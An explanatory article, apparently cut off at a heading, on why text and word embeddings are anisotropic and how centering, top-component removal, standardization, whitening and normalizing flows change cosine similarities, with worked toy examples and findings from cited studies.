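# Correcting anisotropic embeddings by centering, top-component removal, standardization, whitening and flows

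## How unrelated words and sentences come to look similar

An embedding is a vector, usually a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, that a model assigns to a word, a word fragment (a token) or a sentence. Programs that handle meaning, such as search engines, compare these vectors instead of the texts. A static embedding is the same wherever the word occurs. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used collections of word vectors from the 2010s, are static. The table where a current language model looks up its input tokens is also static. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) describes it as a fixed mapping from token identities to vectors. A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding text. For example, the language models BERT and GPT-2 produce a different vector for "dog" in every sentence that contains it.

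Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A high value doesn't always mean that two texts are close in meaning, though users tend to read it that way. In Sentence-T5-base, a model for embedding sentences, the average cosine between two vocabulary items is about 0.8, according to *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). When they repeatedly appended the Romanian word "lucrarea" to one sentence of a random Wikipedia pair, the pair's cosine also moved to about 0.8, whatever the sentences were about.

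### An offset and a dominant direction

Two different faults can produce misleading cosines, and an example with four words can show the difference. The first coordinate is +1 for animals and −1 for objects, and the second is +1 for large things and −1 for small ones. Then "elephant" is (1, 1), "mouse" is (1, −1), "truck" is (−1, 1) and "wristwatch" is (−1, −1). The elephant has cosine 0 with the mouse and the truck, and −1 with the wristwatch.

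The mean vector μ is the average of all the embeddings, here (0, 0). The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean, here 1 for both coordinates. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is 0 here because whether something is an animal is unrelated to its size. Subtracting μ from every embedding centers the cloud of points. Principal components are perpendicular directions through the centered cloud. The first is the direction with the most variance, the second has the most of what remains, and so on. Here the variance is the same in every direction.

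Appending a third coordinate with the value 4 to every word's vector adds a shared offset without creating a dominant direction of variance. The mean becomes (0, 0, 4), and the elephant's cosine rises to 0.89 with the mouse and the truck and to 0.78 with the wristwatch, so all the words look similar. But the variances of the first two coordinates have not changed, the new coordinate has no variance, and the wristwatch is still the elephant's least similar word.

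The other fault appears if we drop the third coordinate and multiply the first by ten. The first principal component now accounts for 99% of the variance. The elephant has cosine 0.98 with the mouse, −0.98 with the truck and −1 with the wristwatch, so size barely affects the comparison. The mean is still zero, and the average cosine over the six pairs is −1/3, the same as before the stretch.

The same separation holds in general. Write each embedding as e = μ + ẽ, where ẽ is what remains after subtraction of the mean. For two embeddings of length one, the cosine is

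cos(e₁, e₂) = ‖μ‖² + μ·ẽ₁ + μ·ẽ₂ + ẽ₁·ẽ₂

The first term raises every pair by the same amount. The last term is a sum over the principal components, and those with the largest variance contribute the largest products, so a few of them can determine how the pairs rank. The two middle terms make an embedding slightly more similar to everything if it leans towards μ more than its neighbors do, so an offset can change the ranking too. The last three terms average to zero over many independently drawn pairs, so the average cosine is ‖μ‖².

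The length of the mean is therefore a quick gauge of the first fault. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) measured lengths from 0.19 to 0.86 across 38 sentence-embedding models. They deliberately included models with long means, so the panel overstates how common large offsets are. Almost all the models they checked produce vectors of length one, so the formula applies. A mean of length 0.85, as in multilingual-e5-large-instruct, implies an average cosine of about 0.72 between random sentences, while the 0.19 of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 implies about 0.04. The offset does not come from the subject matter or language of the reference texts, at least in the e5 model, where a mean computed from ten languages had a cosine of 0.97 with the mean from English alone.

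Static word vectors have both faults. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the word vectors in every set they examined shared a common vector, about a sixth to a half as long as the average word vector. After they subtracted it, much of what remained in most word vectors lay along about 8 directions out of 300. The top two of these directions tracked word frequency, which is not what a comparison of meanings should measure.

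The two faults are easy to confuse because principal components computed without centering mix them, and the top direction is then essentially the mean, μ. Ren and colleagues checked this on five models. On the four with long means, the top uncentered direction matched μ almost perfectly, with cosines of 0.9998 or more. The top direction of the centered embeddings was much less aligned with μ, with cosines of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.51 on those four models and 0.27 on the fifth. This is the best available evidence that offset and dominant variance are separate in current models as well as in toy examples.

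### Three measures of isotropy

Researchers call a set of embeddings anisotropic when it uses some directions far more than others, and isotropic when it uses all directions evenly. But they have used "anisotropic" in two senses and measured each differently.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations*, defined isotropy as vectors being uniform in direction, and measured anisotropy by the average cosine between randomly sampled words. The closer the average is to 1, the narrower the cone containing the vectors. For GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh used these averages as baselines. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word means that context has changed the word's vector a great deal.

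The problem with this measure is that, by the formula above, it essentially measures the offset. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three flat clouds of points centered on zero, whose variance along one axis is 1, 3 and 75 times the variance along the other. By average cosine, all three are perfectly isotropic, although the last is close to a line. Centering alone can therefore bring the average cosine of any such embeddings near zero without making their variance any less concentrated.

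A second measure uses the partition function, Z(c) = Σ exp(c·v), where the sum runs over all embeddings v and c is a vector of length one. If the embeddings are spread evenly, Z(c) is about the same for every c, so the ratio min Z(c)/max Z(c) is close to 1. Mu and Viswanath expand the exponential and find that, to first order, the ratio depends only on the mean, while the second-order term adds the spread along each direction. Because checking every direction is impossible, they evaluate Z only at the eigenvectors of VᵀV (the uncentered principal directions), where V is the matrix of embeddings.

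In principle this covers both faults, but the first-order term is often much larger than the second-order term. The ratio also depends on the length of the vectors, because for short vectors every exponential is close to 1 whatever the shape of the cloud. Mu and Viswanath report ratios of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. The two have similar offsets relative to vector length (0.34 and 0.38), but GloVe's vectors are four times as long, and that alone lowers its ratio. The measure can also be uninformative. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models under varied settings, and most of the ratios were near 0.5 while the average cosine varied widely.

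Rudman and colleagues start from the other meaning of isotropy: equal variance in all directions, or a covariance matrix proportional to the identity. Their IsoScore rotates the cloud onto its n principal components, takes the list of variances λ₁ to λₙ, rescales the list to a standard length, and measures its distance from a list of ones. After a final rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the steps reduce to

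IsoScore = [(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² − 1] / (n − 1)

If k of n directions carry equal variance and the others carry none, the score is (k − 1)/(n − 1), so five directions out of nine give 0.5. The three flat clouds score about 1, 0.6 and 0.03. The contextual embeddings of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT scored below 0.18 in every layer.

IsoScore is designed not to depend on the mean. A perfectly round cloud far from the origin scores 1 even if every cosine within it is 0.99. IsoScore also doesn't distinguish between shapes with equal variance in every direction, so a ball and a cube both score 1. Detecting both a nonzero mean and unequal variances therefore requires the length of the mean (or the average cosine) and a measure of the variances after centering.

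The choice of measure has led to a disagreement about how much centering fixes. Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that the embeddings of Transformer language models are close to isotropic once one subtracts their mean, so the whole problem is a common offset. More recent papers, including *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeat the finding. Rudman and colleagues object that it rests on the partition ratio, which is near 1 for centered data whether or not the data are isotropic. Figures from Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, give the objection some support. One of their models had token embeddings with practically no offset and a partition ratio of 0.94, yet the largest singular value of its embedding matrix was still about 20 times the smallest (singular values are proportional to standard deviations when the mean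 is zero). This gap does not prove that a few directions dominate, but it shows that a ratio near 1 does not guarantee even variance. The claim that the offset is the whole problem therefore remains unproven.

### Where the faults come from

The oldest explanation combines word frequency with the softmax, which turns a language model's scores for all tokens into probabilities. Each training step moves the embedding of the correct next token towards the model's internal state and the embeddings of all other tokens away from it. Rare tokens are almost never the correct one, so training mostly pushes their embeddings away, and in much the same direction. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) identifies one part of the gradient on rare tokens as the key cause of the problem for all tokens.

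Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out a gap in this account. Because the probabilities sum to one, the pushes and pulls cancel, and under plain gradient descent the mean embedding would never move. But most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each token's update according to the size of its past gradients. Rare tokens have smaller gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates and the updates no longer cancel. When they scaled all tokens' updates by the same factor, the length of the mean embedding fell from 0.63–0.82 of the average embedding's length to 0.01–0.03. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation, but it applies only to the offset in token embeddings.

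Contextual embeddings are harder to explain. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found high average cosines in Transformers that read characters or bytes, and in most of those they tested on speech and images. Rare words can't be the cause in these models. Most convolutional image networks, which lack self-attention (the operation by which a Transformer weighs the parts of its input against one another), did not show the effect. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favors sharply focused attention and that this pulls the vectors in a common direction, but their evidence shows only that the two develop together. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) give a counterexample, finding that the larger Pythia models, which are Transformers, have isotropic embeddings.

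Newer work has not settled the cause. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the role of token frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens move less during training (movement and log frequency have a correlation of about −0.5), but the pattern is weak or absent in two EuroBERT models. Kulkarni and colleagues show that batch size and weight decay, two routine training settings, strongly affect how evenly a model's output embeddings spread across directions. Several causes probably operate at once, in proportions that vary between models.

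### How researchers score the evidence

Most tests of a correction compare cosines with human ratings of similarity. People rate pairs of words in word-similarity tests and pairs of sentences in semantic textual similarity (STS) tests, for instance from 0 for unrelated to 5 for equivalent. The score is usually Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs and equals 1 when the two orders agree. Suppose three pairs have human ratings of 5, 3 and 1. Cosines of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 give a correlation of 1, and so do cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

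An offset that raised all cosines equally would not change an STS score, even if it made the cosines misleading. So if subtracting the mean improves the score, it must have changed how some pairs rank by similarity. But a uniform rise can cause false positives in a program that flags every pair above a fixed threshold as a duplicate.

Larger benchmarks add other tasks, such as retrieval and classification. In retrieval, a system ranks documents by their similarity to a query, and the score is higher when relevant documents are near the top. In classification, a simple model learns to predict labels from the embeddings, and the score is typically the share it gets right. Classification need not use cosines, and a linear classifier with a constant term can absorb a shared offset without centering. The Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark (MMTEB), as Ren and colleagues used it, comprises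 323 classification tasks, 182 retrieval tasks and 119 others. Task scores are stronger evidence than any gain in isotropy, because none of the geometric measures that Kulkarni and colleagues examined reliably predicted how well a model performed.

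## What each correction does to the vectors

The corrections leave the model itself alone. Each one takes finished embeddings, estimates some statistics from a reference set and then applies the same function to every vector. Ren and colleagues, for example, estimated everything from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and used no task labels. The functions differ, and so do their answers to the question of which text is closest to a given one. Four points in a plane are enough to show it:

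A = (13, 1), B = (13, −1), C = (7, 1), D = (7, −1)

A has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with C, 0.988 with B and 0.976 with D. All three are high, and C's is the highest. Whether C should be the nearest to A depends on what the coordinates represent. If the first is word frequency and the second is meaning, C should be nearest because it shares A's second coordinate. If the first is topic and the second is noise, B should be nearest. The formulas below use only the numbers, so they give the same result in both cases.

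### Centering

Centering subtracts the mean vector μ of the reference set:

x̃ = x − μ

The mean of the four points is (10, 0), and subtracting it gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The cosine of A is now (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 with B, −0.8 with C and −1 with D. B has replaced C as A's nearest point by cosine, although the distances between the points are unchanged (2 from A to B, 6 from A to C). Only the origin from which cosine measures angles has changed. From the old origin, A and C lay in almost the same direction, so the distance between them barely affected their cosine.

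The first coordinate still supplies 9 of the 10 units in A's squared length, so it dominates the comparison. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the same problem in the final layers of the language models GPT-2 and XLNet. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine, but one to three of the 768 coordinates still drove the differences between pairs.

Many implementations then divide each centered vector by its length. This changes dot products but not cosines. It can also make the mean slightly nonzero again, because vectors of different lengths are scaled by different amounts.

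### Deleting directions

Mean-direction removal deletes the part of each vector that lies along the mean. With μ̂ = μ/‖μ‖, the mean scaled to length one, it computes

x′ = x − (x·μ̂)μ̂

and then rescales x′ to length one. Since μ itself lies along μ̂, the whole offset disappears. The result before rescaling is the same as if one had centered the vectors and then also deleted whatever variation they had along μ̂. That extra deletion is the only difference from centering. Ren and colleagues favor it because, by their argument, it is less sensitive to errors in the estimate of μ.

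In the example, μ̂ is (1, 0), so the first coordinate of each vector becomes 0. A and C both become (0, 1), while B and D become (0, −1). A then has cosine similarity 1 with C and −1 with B.

All-but-the-top, the method of Mu and Viswanath, picks its directions by variance instead. It has three steps:

1. Compute μ and subtract it from every vector v to get ṽ.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centered vectors.
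3. Subtract from each vector its components along the first D of them.

The centered example has variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so u₁ is (1, 0). Deleting it makes C nearest again, with a cosine of 1 against −1 for B. All-but-the-top and removing the mean direction agree here only because the mean points along the top component. Suppose the offset were in a third coordinate instead, making A (3, 1, 10), B (3, −1, 10) and so on. Removing the mean direction would then give the same cosines as centering, 0.8 for B and −0.8 for C, while all-but-the-top would still give −1 and 1. Real models are mostly closer to this second arrangement, since the mean and the top centered component lined up poorly in four of the five models that Ren and colleagues checked.

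The only setting to choose is D, the number of top components to remove. Mu and Viswanath recommend about d/100, where d is the number of coordinates. For 300-dimensional word vectors that means 3, and they used 3 for word2vec but 2 for GloVe. Timkey and van Schijndel applied the rule to 768-dimensional contextual embeddings and removed 7, but found that the outcome depended heavily on D. The rule comes from experience with static word vectors and has no derivation.

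The original algorithm also has a quirk in its third step, which reads

v′ = ṽ − Σᵢ (uᵢ·v)uᵢ, with i running from 1 to D

The projection uses the uncentered vector v, not ṽ. Substituting v = ṽ + μ splits the result in two:

v′ = [ṽ − Σᵢ (uᵢ·ṽ)uᵢ] − Σᵢ (uᵢ·μ)uᵢ

The bracketed expression is the intended result. The last term is the same for every word, so the algorithm removes one shared offset and adds another. In the example, A becomes (3, 1) − 13·(1, 0) = (−10, 1) and B becomes (−10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but it should be −1.

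The leftover offset is as long as the projection of μ onto the deleted components, so the example, where μ lies entirely along u₁, is the worst case. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that deleting a single component this way would leave an offset of about 0.39 in the Snowflake model and at most 0.06 in their other four models, on vectors of length one. Later versions of the algorithm, in *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (Liu, Ungar and Sedoc, 2018) and in Ren and colleagues' paper, leave no offset because they use the centered vector in the projection.

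Liu and colleagues objected that all-but-the-top either deletes a component completely or leaves it intact. Their method dampens components with higher variance more strongly. It multiplies the component along uᵢ by c/(λᵢ + c), where λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ and c is a constant. The algorithm has no centering step and computes λᵢ from the uncentered vectors, so it dampens the offset too. On the centered example with c = 1, the factors are 0.1 and 0.5. A becomes (0.3, 0.5), and its cosine is 0.47 with C and −0.47 with B.

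It may seem odd that a softer method still reverses the ranking that centering produced. The reason is easy to find if we let g₁ and g₂ be the factors by which a method multiplies the two centered coordinates. Then

cos(A, B) = (9g₁² − g₂²) / (9g₁² + g₂²)

and cos(A, C) is the same number with the opposite sign. Everything depends on the ratio g₁/g₂. Above 1/3, B is nearer to A, and below 1/3, C is. The ratio is 1 for centering, 0 for deletion and 0.2 for the damping just described. So damping can push a strong component below the weak ones, and it does so to any component whose variance is large enough compared with c. A ratio of exactly 1/3 evens the two directions out, which is the aim of the next two methods.

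### Standardization

Standardization centers the vectors and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Timkey and van Schijndel proposed standardization as a remedy for rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates so large or variable that they dominate cosine similarity. In the final layer of XLNet, one coordinate had an average value of 180, while the rest averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After centering, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ gives every coordinate the same weight on average.

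In the example, the standard deviations are 3 and 1, and the points move to the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). B and C now both have a cosine of 0 with A, and D's cosine with A stays at −1.

This success depends on the dominant direction lying along a coordinate axis. Rotate the centered points by 45 degrees and they become, to two decimals,

A = (1.41, 2.83), B = (2.83, 1.41), C = (−2.83, −1.41), D = (−1.41, −2.83)

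Rotation preserves distances and angles, so the cosines of A with B and C are still 0.8 and −0.8. But both coordinates now have variance 5, so standardization divides everything by √5 and leaves the cosines unchanged. One direction still has nine times the variance of the other, but it now runs diagonally and appears in the coordinates only as a correlation of 0.8 between them. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that standardization gives every coordinate variance one but leaves the correlations in place. Standardization therefore suits rogue dimensions, which are single coordinates by definition, but it can do little about a dominant direction spread over hundreds of coordinates.

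### Whitening

Whitening also removes the correlations. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, the d × d table with the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Whitening looks for a matrix W such that the vectors z = W(x − μ) have the identity matrix as their covariance, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The covariance of z is WΣWᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Setting this equal to the identity and solving for Σ gives the condition

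WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Infinitely many matrices satisfy it, because rotating a set of uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance leaves them uncorrelated with equal variance. The two common choices start from the decomposition Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances λ₁, λ₂, and so on:

- PCA whitening, W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, expresses each vector in terms of the principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation.
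- ZCA whitening, W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, does the same and then rotates the result back to the original axes.

Kessy and colleagues proved that ZCA whitening keeps the vectors as close as possible, in average squared distance, to the centered originals, while PCA whitening puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, applied PCA whitening to sentence embeddings. Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024), in *Isotropy Matters*, chose ZCA for code search, the task of finding code that matches a description in words.

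For cosine similarity within one set of embeddings, the choice makes no difference. The inner product of two whitened vectors is

[W(x − μ)]ᵀ[W(y − μ)] = (x − μ)ᵀWᵀW(y − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ)

W no longer appears in the inner product. A vector's squared length is its inner product with itself, so the cosine between two given vectors depends only on μ and Σ and is the same for every valid W. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the components of the two centered vectors along uᵢ, the inner product is Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ/λᵢ. This is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0 for A and B, and −9/9 + 1/1 = 0 for A and C, so B and C are equally similar to A.

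Rotating the points by 45 degrees no longer matters. The covariance matrix becomes

Σ = [5 4; 4 5]

(the semicolon separates the rows). Its principal components still have variances 9 and 1, and the cosines are still 0. PCA whitening puts the rotated points at the corners (±1, ±1), as before. ZCA whitening puts them at (0, 1.41), (1.41, 0), (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), which is the same square turned by 45°. More generally, applying any invertible linear map to the embeddings before whitening leaves the whitened cosines unchanged, whereas standardization removes only the effect of rescaling each coordinate separately. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between the two methods.

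The argument assumes that the same W whitens both vectors. Diera and colleagues whitened code snippets with one matrix and descriptions with another, then compared across the two sets. The product W₁ᵀW₂ then appears in the middle of the formula, so the choice of rotation affects the cosines. PCA whitening would express each set in its own principal components, and the fifth component of the code need not correspond to the fifth component of the descriptions. ZCA whitening is the safer choice here because it returns both sets to the model's original axes.

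Some users keep only the first k coordinates after PCA whitening. *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021) brought whitening to sentence embeddings as a simpler alternative to learned nonlinear maps. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes the shortened form, which saves storage and speeds up search. Shortening discards the lowest-variance components, while all-but-the-top discards the highest-variance ones. In the example, keeping one coordinate gives A a cosine of 1 with B and −1 with C, whereas all-but-the-top gives −1 with B and 1 with C.

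### Softening the whitening

Dividing by the standard deviation is risky when the standard deviation is close to zero. A direction in which the embeddings hardly vary may contain little except noise, and whitening enlarges it until it counts as much as any other. The usual remedy is to add a constant ε to every variance first. In the ZCA form this gives

W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The inner product becomes (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + εI)⁻¹(y − μ). Diera and colleagues call the method Soft-ZCA, though the formula is older. *Improving STDP-based Visual Feature Learning with Whitening* (2020), for instance, uses it on images.

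In the example, the cosines of A with B and A with C tie at 0 when ε = 0. As ε increases, the cosine of A and B rises steadily, to 0.29 at ε = 1 and 0.67 at ε = 9, and approaches 0.8 as ε grows without limit. The cosine of A and C is always the negative of the cosine of A and B. Raising ε therefore moves the result from full whitening towards plain centering.

Whether the result is closer to full whitening or to centering depends on how large ε is relative to the variances. Embeddings of length one have an average variance per direction of (1 − ‖μ‖²)/d, which is about 0.0003 with 1,024 coordinates and a mean of length 0.85. The ε of 10⁻⁶ that Ren and colleagues used is much smaller, so it prevents division by zero and softens the whitening only in the very weakest directions. An ε of 0.1 on the same vectors would have almost the same effect as centering. Diera and colleagues tried values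 from 0.0001 to 1 and found that the best one varied from model to model.

Huang and colleagues' covariance formula leaves out the usual division by the number of sentences. In full whitening, this omission only rescales all the vectors by the same factor, which cancels in the cosine. With an added ε, the omission would change the result.

Instead of a constant, Holstege and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which keeps the principal components but adjusts each variance separately, by an amount that depends on the numbers of samples and coordinates. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) describes a minimal remedy that adds just enough to make the smallest variance positive, and only if that variance is negative or practically zero. This keeps the computation from failing but does nothing about directions whose variance is merely very small.

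### Whitening with too few samples

When a direction has low estimated variance, the sample is often the reason. The mean has d entries to estimate, but the covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 295,296 for embeddings with 768 coordinates. If the reference set is small, many directions have low estimated variance by chance, and some have none.

Fitting the whitening to A, B and C without D reproduces the extreme case. The three points form a triangle in the plane, and whitening turns any triangle into an equilateral one, so the cosine of each pair is −1/2. A would end up as far from B as from C even if B were a near-duplicate of A.

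The same happens in any number of dimensions if there are at most d + 1 samples and they are independent, in the sense that none of them lies in the flat space (line, plane and so on) that passes through the others. The proof takes four steps:

1. Stack the n centered samples as the rows of a matrix X̃ and write its singular value decomposition, X̃ = PSUᵀ. S is diagonal and contains the standard deviations times √n, and the columns of P have length one and are at right angles to each other.
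2. Whitening divides out the standard deviations. In terms of the principal components, the whitened samples are the rows of √n·P, and the table of all their inner products is nPPᵀ.
3. The centered samples add up to zero, so every column of P is at right angles to the vector of n ones. Independence means that P has n − 1 columns, and that is as many perpendicular directions as there are at right angles to the vector of ones.
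4. PPᵀ is therefore the projection onto everything perpendicular to that vector. It has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere, whatever the data were.

Each whitened sample thus has squared length n − 1 and an inner product of −1 with every other, so every pair has the cosine

−1/(n − 1)

All the fitted points are equally dissimilar, so their similarities contain no information about the texts. (With fewer than d + 1 samples, some directions have exactly zero variance, and the result assumes that the method skips them.) *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) derives the version without centering, which holds for up to d samples and makes every cosine between them 0.

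Such small samples do occur. One of the test sets that Diera and colleagues used has 1,070 pairs of code and description, and one of their models, Code Llama, produces embeddings with 4,096 coordinates. They fitted the whitening to the test set. Full whitening would have given any two code snippets in it the same cosine, about −0.001, erasing any information in the embeddings about which snippets resemble each other. The search ranking would still have carried some information, because it compared snippets with descriptions, which had their own whitening matrix.

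Softening helps because it keeps the method from fully equalizing the directions. In the triangle of A, B and C, setting ε = 1 gives A a cosine of −0.14 with B and −0.64 with C, so B is again closer to A than C is, as it is after centering alone.

Whitening gradually loses a smaller share of the information as the sample grows. Wadia and colleagues count the numbers needed to describe the information in a dataset's inner products. For 1,000 samples with 768 coordinates, their formulas give about 473,000 before whitening and at most 178,000 after it. For 100,000 samples, the loss is under half a percent. Ren and colleagues used 100,000 sentences, which is plenty by this standard, so any harm whitening does in their tests must have another cause.

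Texts outside the sample may vary in directions where the sample did not. A method that skips directions of zero variance deletes that part of the new vector. A method that uses a small ε multiplies that part by 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, so these directions can dominate the comparison.

### Normalizing flows

Whitening controls only the mean and the covariance. The whitened example has zero mean and identity covariance, but its points are the four corners of a square, not a smooth round cloud. Uncorrelated coordinates can also still depend on each other in nonlinear ways. A normalizing flow is meant to match the whole distribution. It is an invertible function f, built from neural networks and trained so that the transformed embeddings follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in d dimensions with the same spread in every direction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in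 *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, applied a flow to BERT sentence embeddings and named the method BERT-flow. They trained only the flow and left BERT unchanged.

Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed embeddings. By the change-of-variables rule of probability, the log-density of an embedding x is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is the density of the standard Gaussian, ∂f/∂x is the matrix of partial derivatives of f (the Jacobian), and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. The first term equals −‖f(x)‖²/2 plus a constant, so maximizing it alone would make f map every embedding to the origin. The second term penalizes that contraction. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) explain this in *NICE*, the paper that introduced this type of flow.

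In the simplest case, x is a single centered number with variance σ², and f multiplies it by a positive factor s. The average log-likelihood is −s²σ²/2 + log s plus a constant, which is highest at s = 1/σ, so the best f is standardization. If f can be any linear map with a shift, the same calculation gives the condition WΣWᵀ = I. Whitening is therefore the linear flow with the highest average log-likelihood, and a nonlinear flow can be seen as an extension of it.

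The practical difficulty is to find nonlinear functions that one can easily invert and whose determinant is cheap to compute. Dinh and colleagues solved it with the additive coupling layer. It splits the coordinates of x into two blocks, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

where m can be any neural network. The inverse needs only a subtraction:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁)

Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting m. The layer leaves the first block unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the blocks. Dinh and colleagues note that it takes at least three layers for every coordinate to influence every other, and they generally used four.

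The Jacobian of a coupling layer is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1 and the layer preserves volume. This makes the likelihood easy to compute, but it also means that no stack of such layers can change the volume of the cloud. In the rotated example, a layer with m(x₁) = −0.8x₁ removes the correlation between the two coordinates and leaves variances of 5 and 1.8. Their product is still 9, as it was for the variances of 9 and 1 along the original principal components, but a standard Gaussian needs a product of 1.

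Another layer has to do the rescaling. Dinh and colleagues add one that multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor Sᵢᵢ, which contributes Σᵢ log |Sᵢᵢ| to the log-likelihood. In the example, dividing the coordinates by √5 and √1.8 completes the whitening, and the cosines of A with B and C are both 0. Li and colleagues also use additive coupling, in a simplified version of the image model Glow that randomly reorders the coordinates and includes a layer called actnorm to shift and rescale them. The coupling layer can also do the rescaling itself by multiplying x₂ by a factor that depends on x₁, as in the RealNVP flow. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (2020) compares the two coupling designs and builds a third, in which some coordinates can expand only if others shrink to match.

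Li and colleagues present invertibility as an advantage of flows over deleting components, because an invertible map discards no information. Centering is also invertible, and so is whitening if no direction has zero variance, so this advantage holds only over methods that delete components. Invertibility also does not guarantee good similarities, because the transformed vector can keep information in a form that the cosine does not use.

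More seriously, the training objective does not determine the similarities between embeddings. Suppose a flow has produced a perfect standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and we then rotate every vector z about the origin by an angle θ(‖z‖) that depends on its length. The Gaussian density depends only on length, which the rotation preserves. The volume factor is 1 because each thin ring of points turns as a whole. The result is therefore the same Gaussian, and every embedding has the same likelihood as before. But the cosine between two vectors of different lengths can change, because they may turn by different angles. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) start with a cosine of 1. If θ is 0 at length 1 and 90 degrees at length 2, their cosine becomes 0, and with another choice of θ it could be −1. In more dimensions, rotating within any one plane by an angle that depends on the vector's full length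 has the same effect.

Whitening doesn't determine a unique map either, but the possible maps differ only by a fixed rotation, which preserves the cosines between vectors. A flow can turn vectors by different amounts and so change their cosines. A map that places paraphrases side by side can therefore have the same likelihood as one that scatters them, as long as both produce a Gaussian.

In practice, the network's design, its starting point and when training stops determine which map is chosen. Li and colleagues trained for a single pass over the target sentences, or for 0.15 of a pass over a larger corpus. They report that the network's size and shape affected performance less than the learning schedule did, and they tuned both on the development set of one similarity benchmark. BERT-flow raised similarity scores, but the Gaussian target alone cannot explain the improvement.

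### The corrections compared

The table gives the number of estimated parameters for embeddings with d coordinates. "Invertible" refers to the map before any rescaling to length one.

| Correction | Parameters estimated | Invertible? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | d | Yes | The shared offset |
| Mean-direction removal | d | No | The offset and all variation along the mean |
| All-but-the-top | d for the mean, plus D directions of d entries each | No | The offset and the D components with the most variance |
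| Standardization | 2d | Yes, unless a coordinate is constant | The offset and the differences in spread between coordinates |
| Full whitening (PCA or ZCA) | d + d(d + 1)/2 | Yes, if every direction has some variance | The offset, all differences in variance and all correlations; with d + 1 samples or fewer, all similarities among them |
| PCA whitening cut to k coordinates | d for the mean, plus k directions and their variances | No | As for full whitening, plus the components with the least variance |
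| Whitening softened by ε | As for full whitening, with ε chosen by the user | Yes | The offset and part of the differences in variance, less as ε grows |
| Normalizing flow | All weights of the flow's networks | Yes | No information, but the original angles and distances, with nothing in the objective to fix the new ones |

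## Scores on word vectors before and after correction

Mu and Viswanath reported the first broad set of before-and-after scores, testing all-but-the-top on static word vectors. Their main tests used published 300-coordinate vectors from word2vec (trained on Google News) and GloVe (trained on web pages). They repeated the tests on two other published collections, RAND-WALK and TSCCA, and on vectors of 300 to 1,000 coordinates that they trained themselves with skip-gram, one of word2vec's two training methods. The offset relative to vector length was smallest in TSCCA's Dutch vectors and largest in one set of skip-gram vectors.

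### Words, categories and sentences

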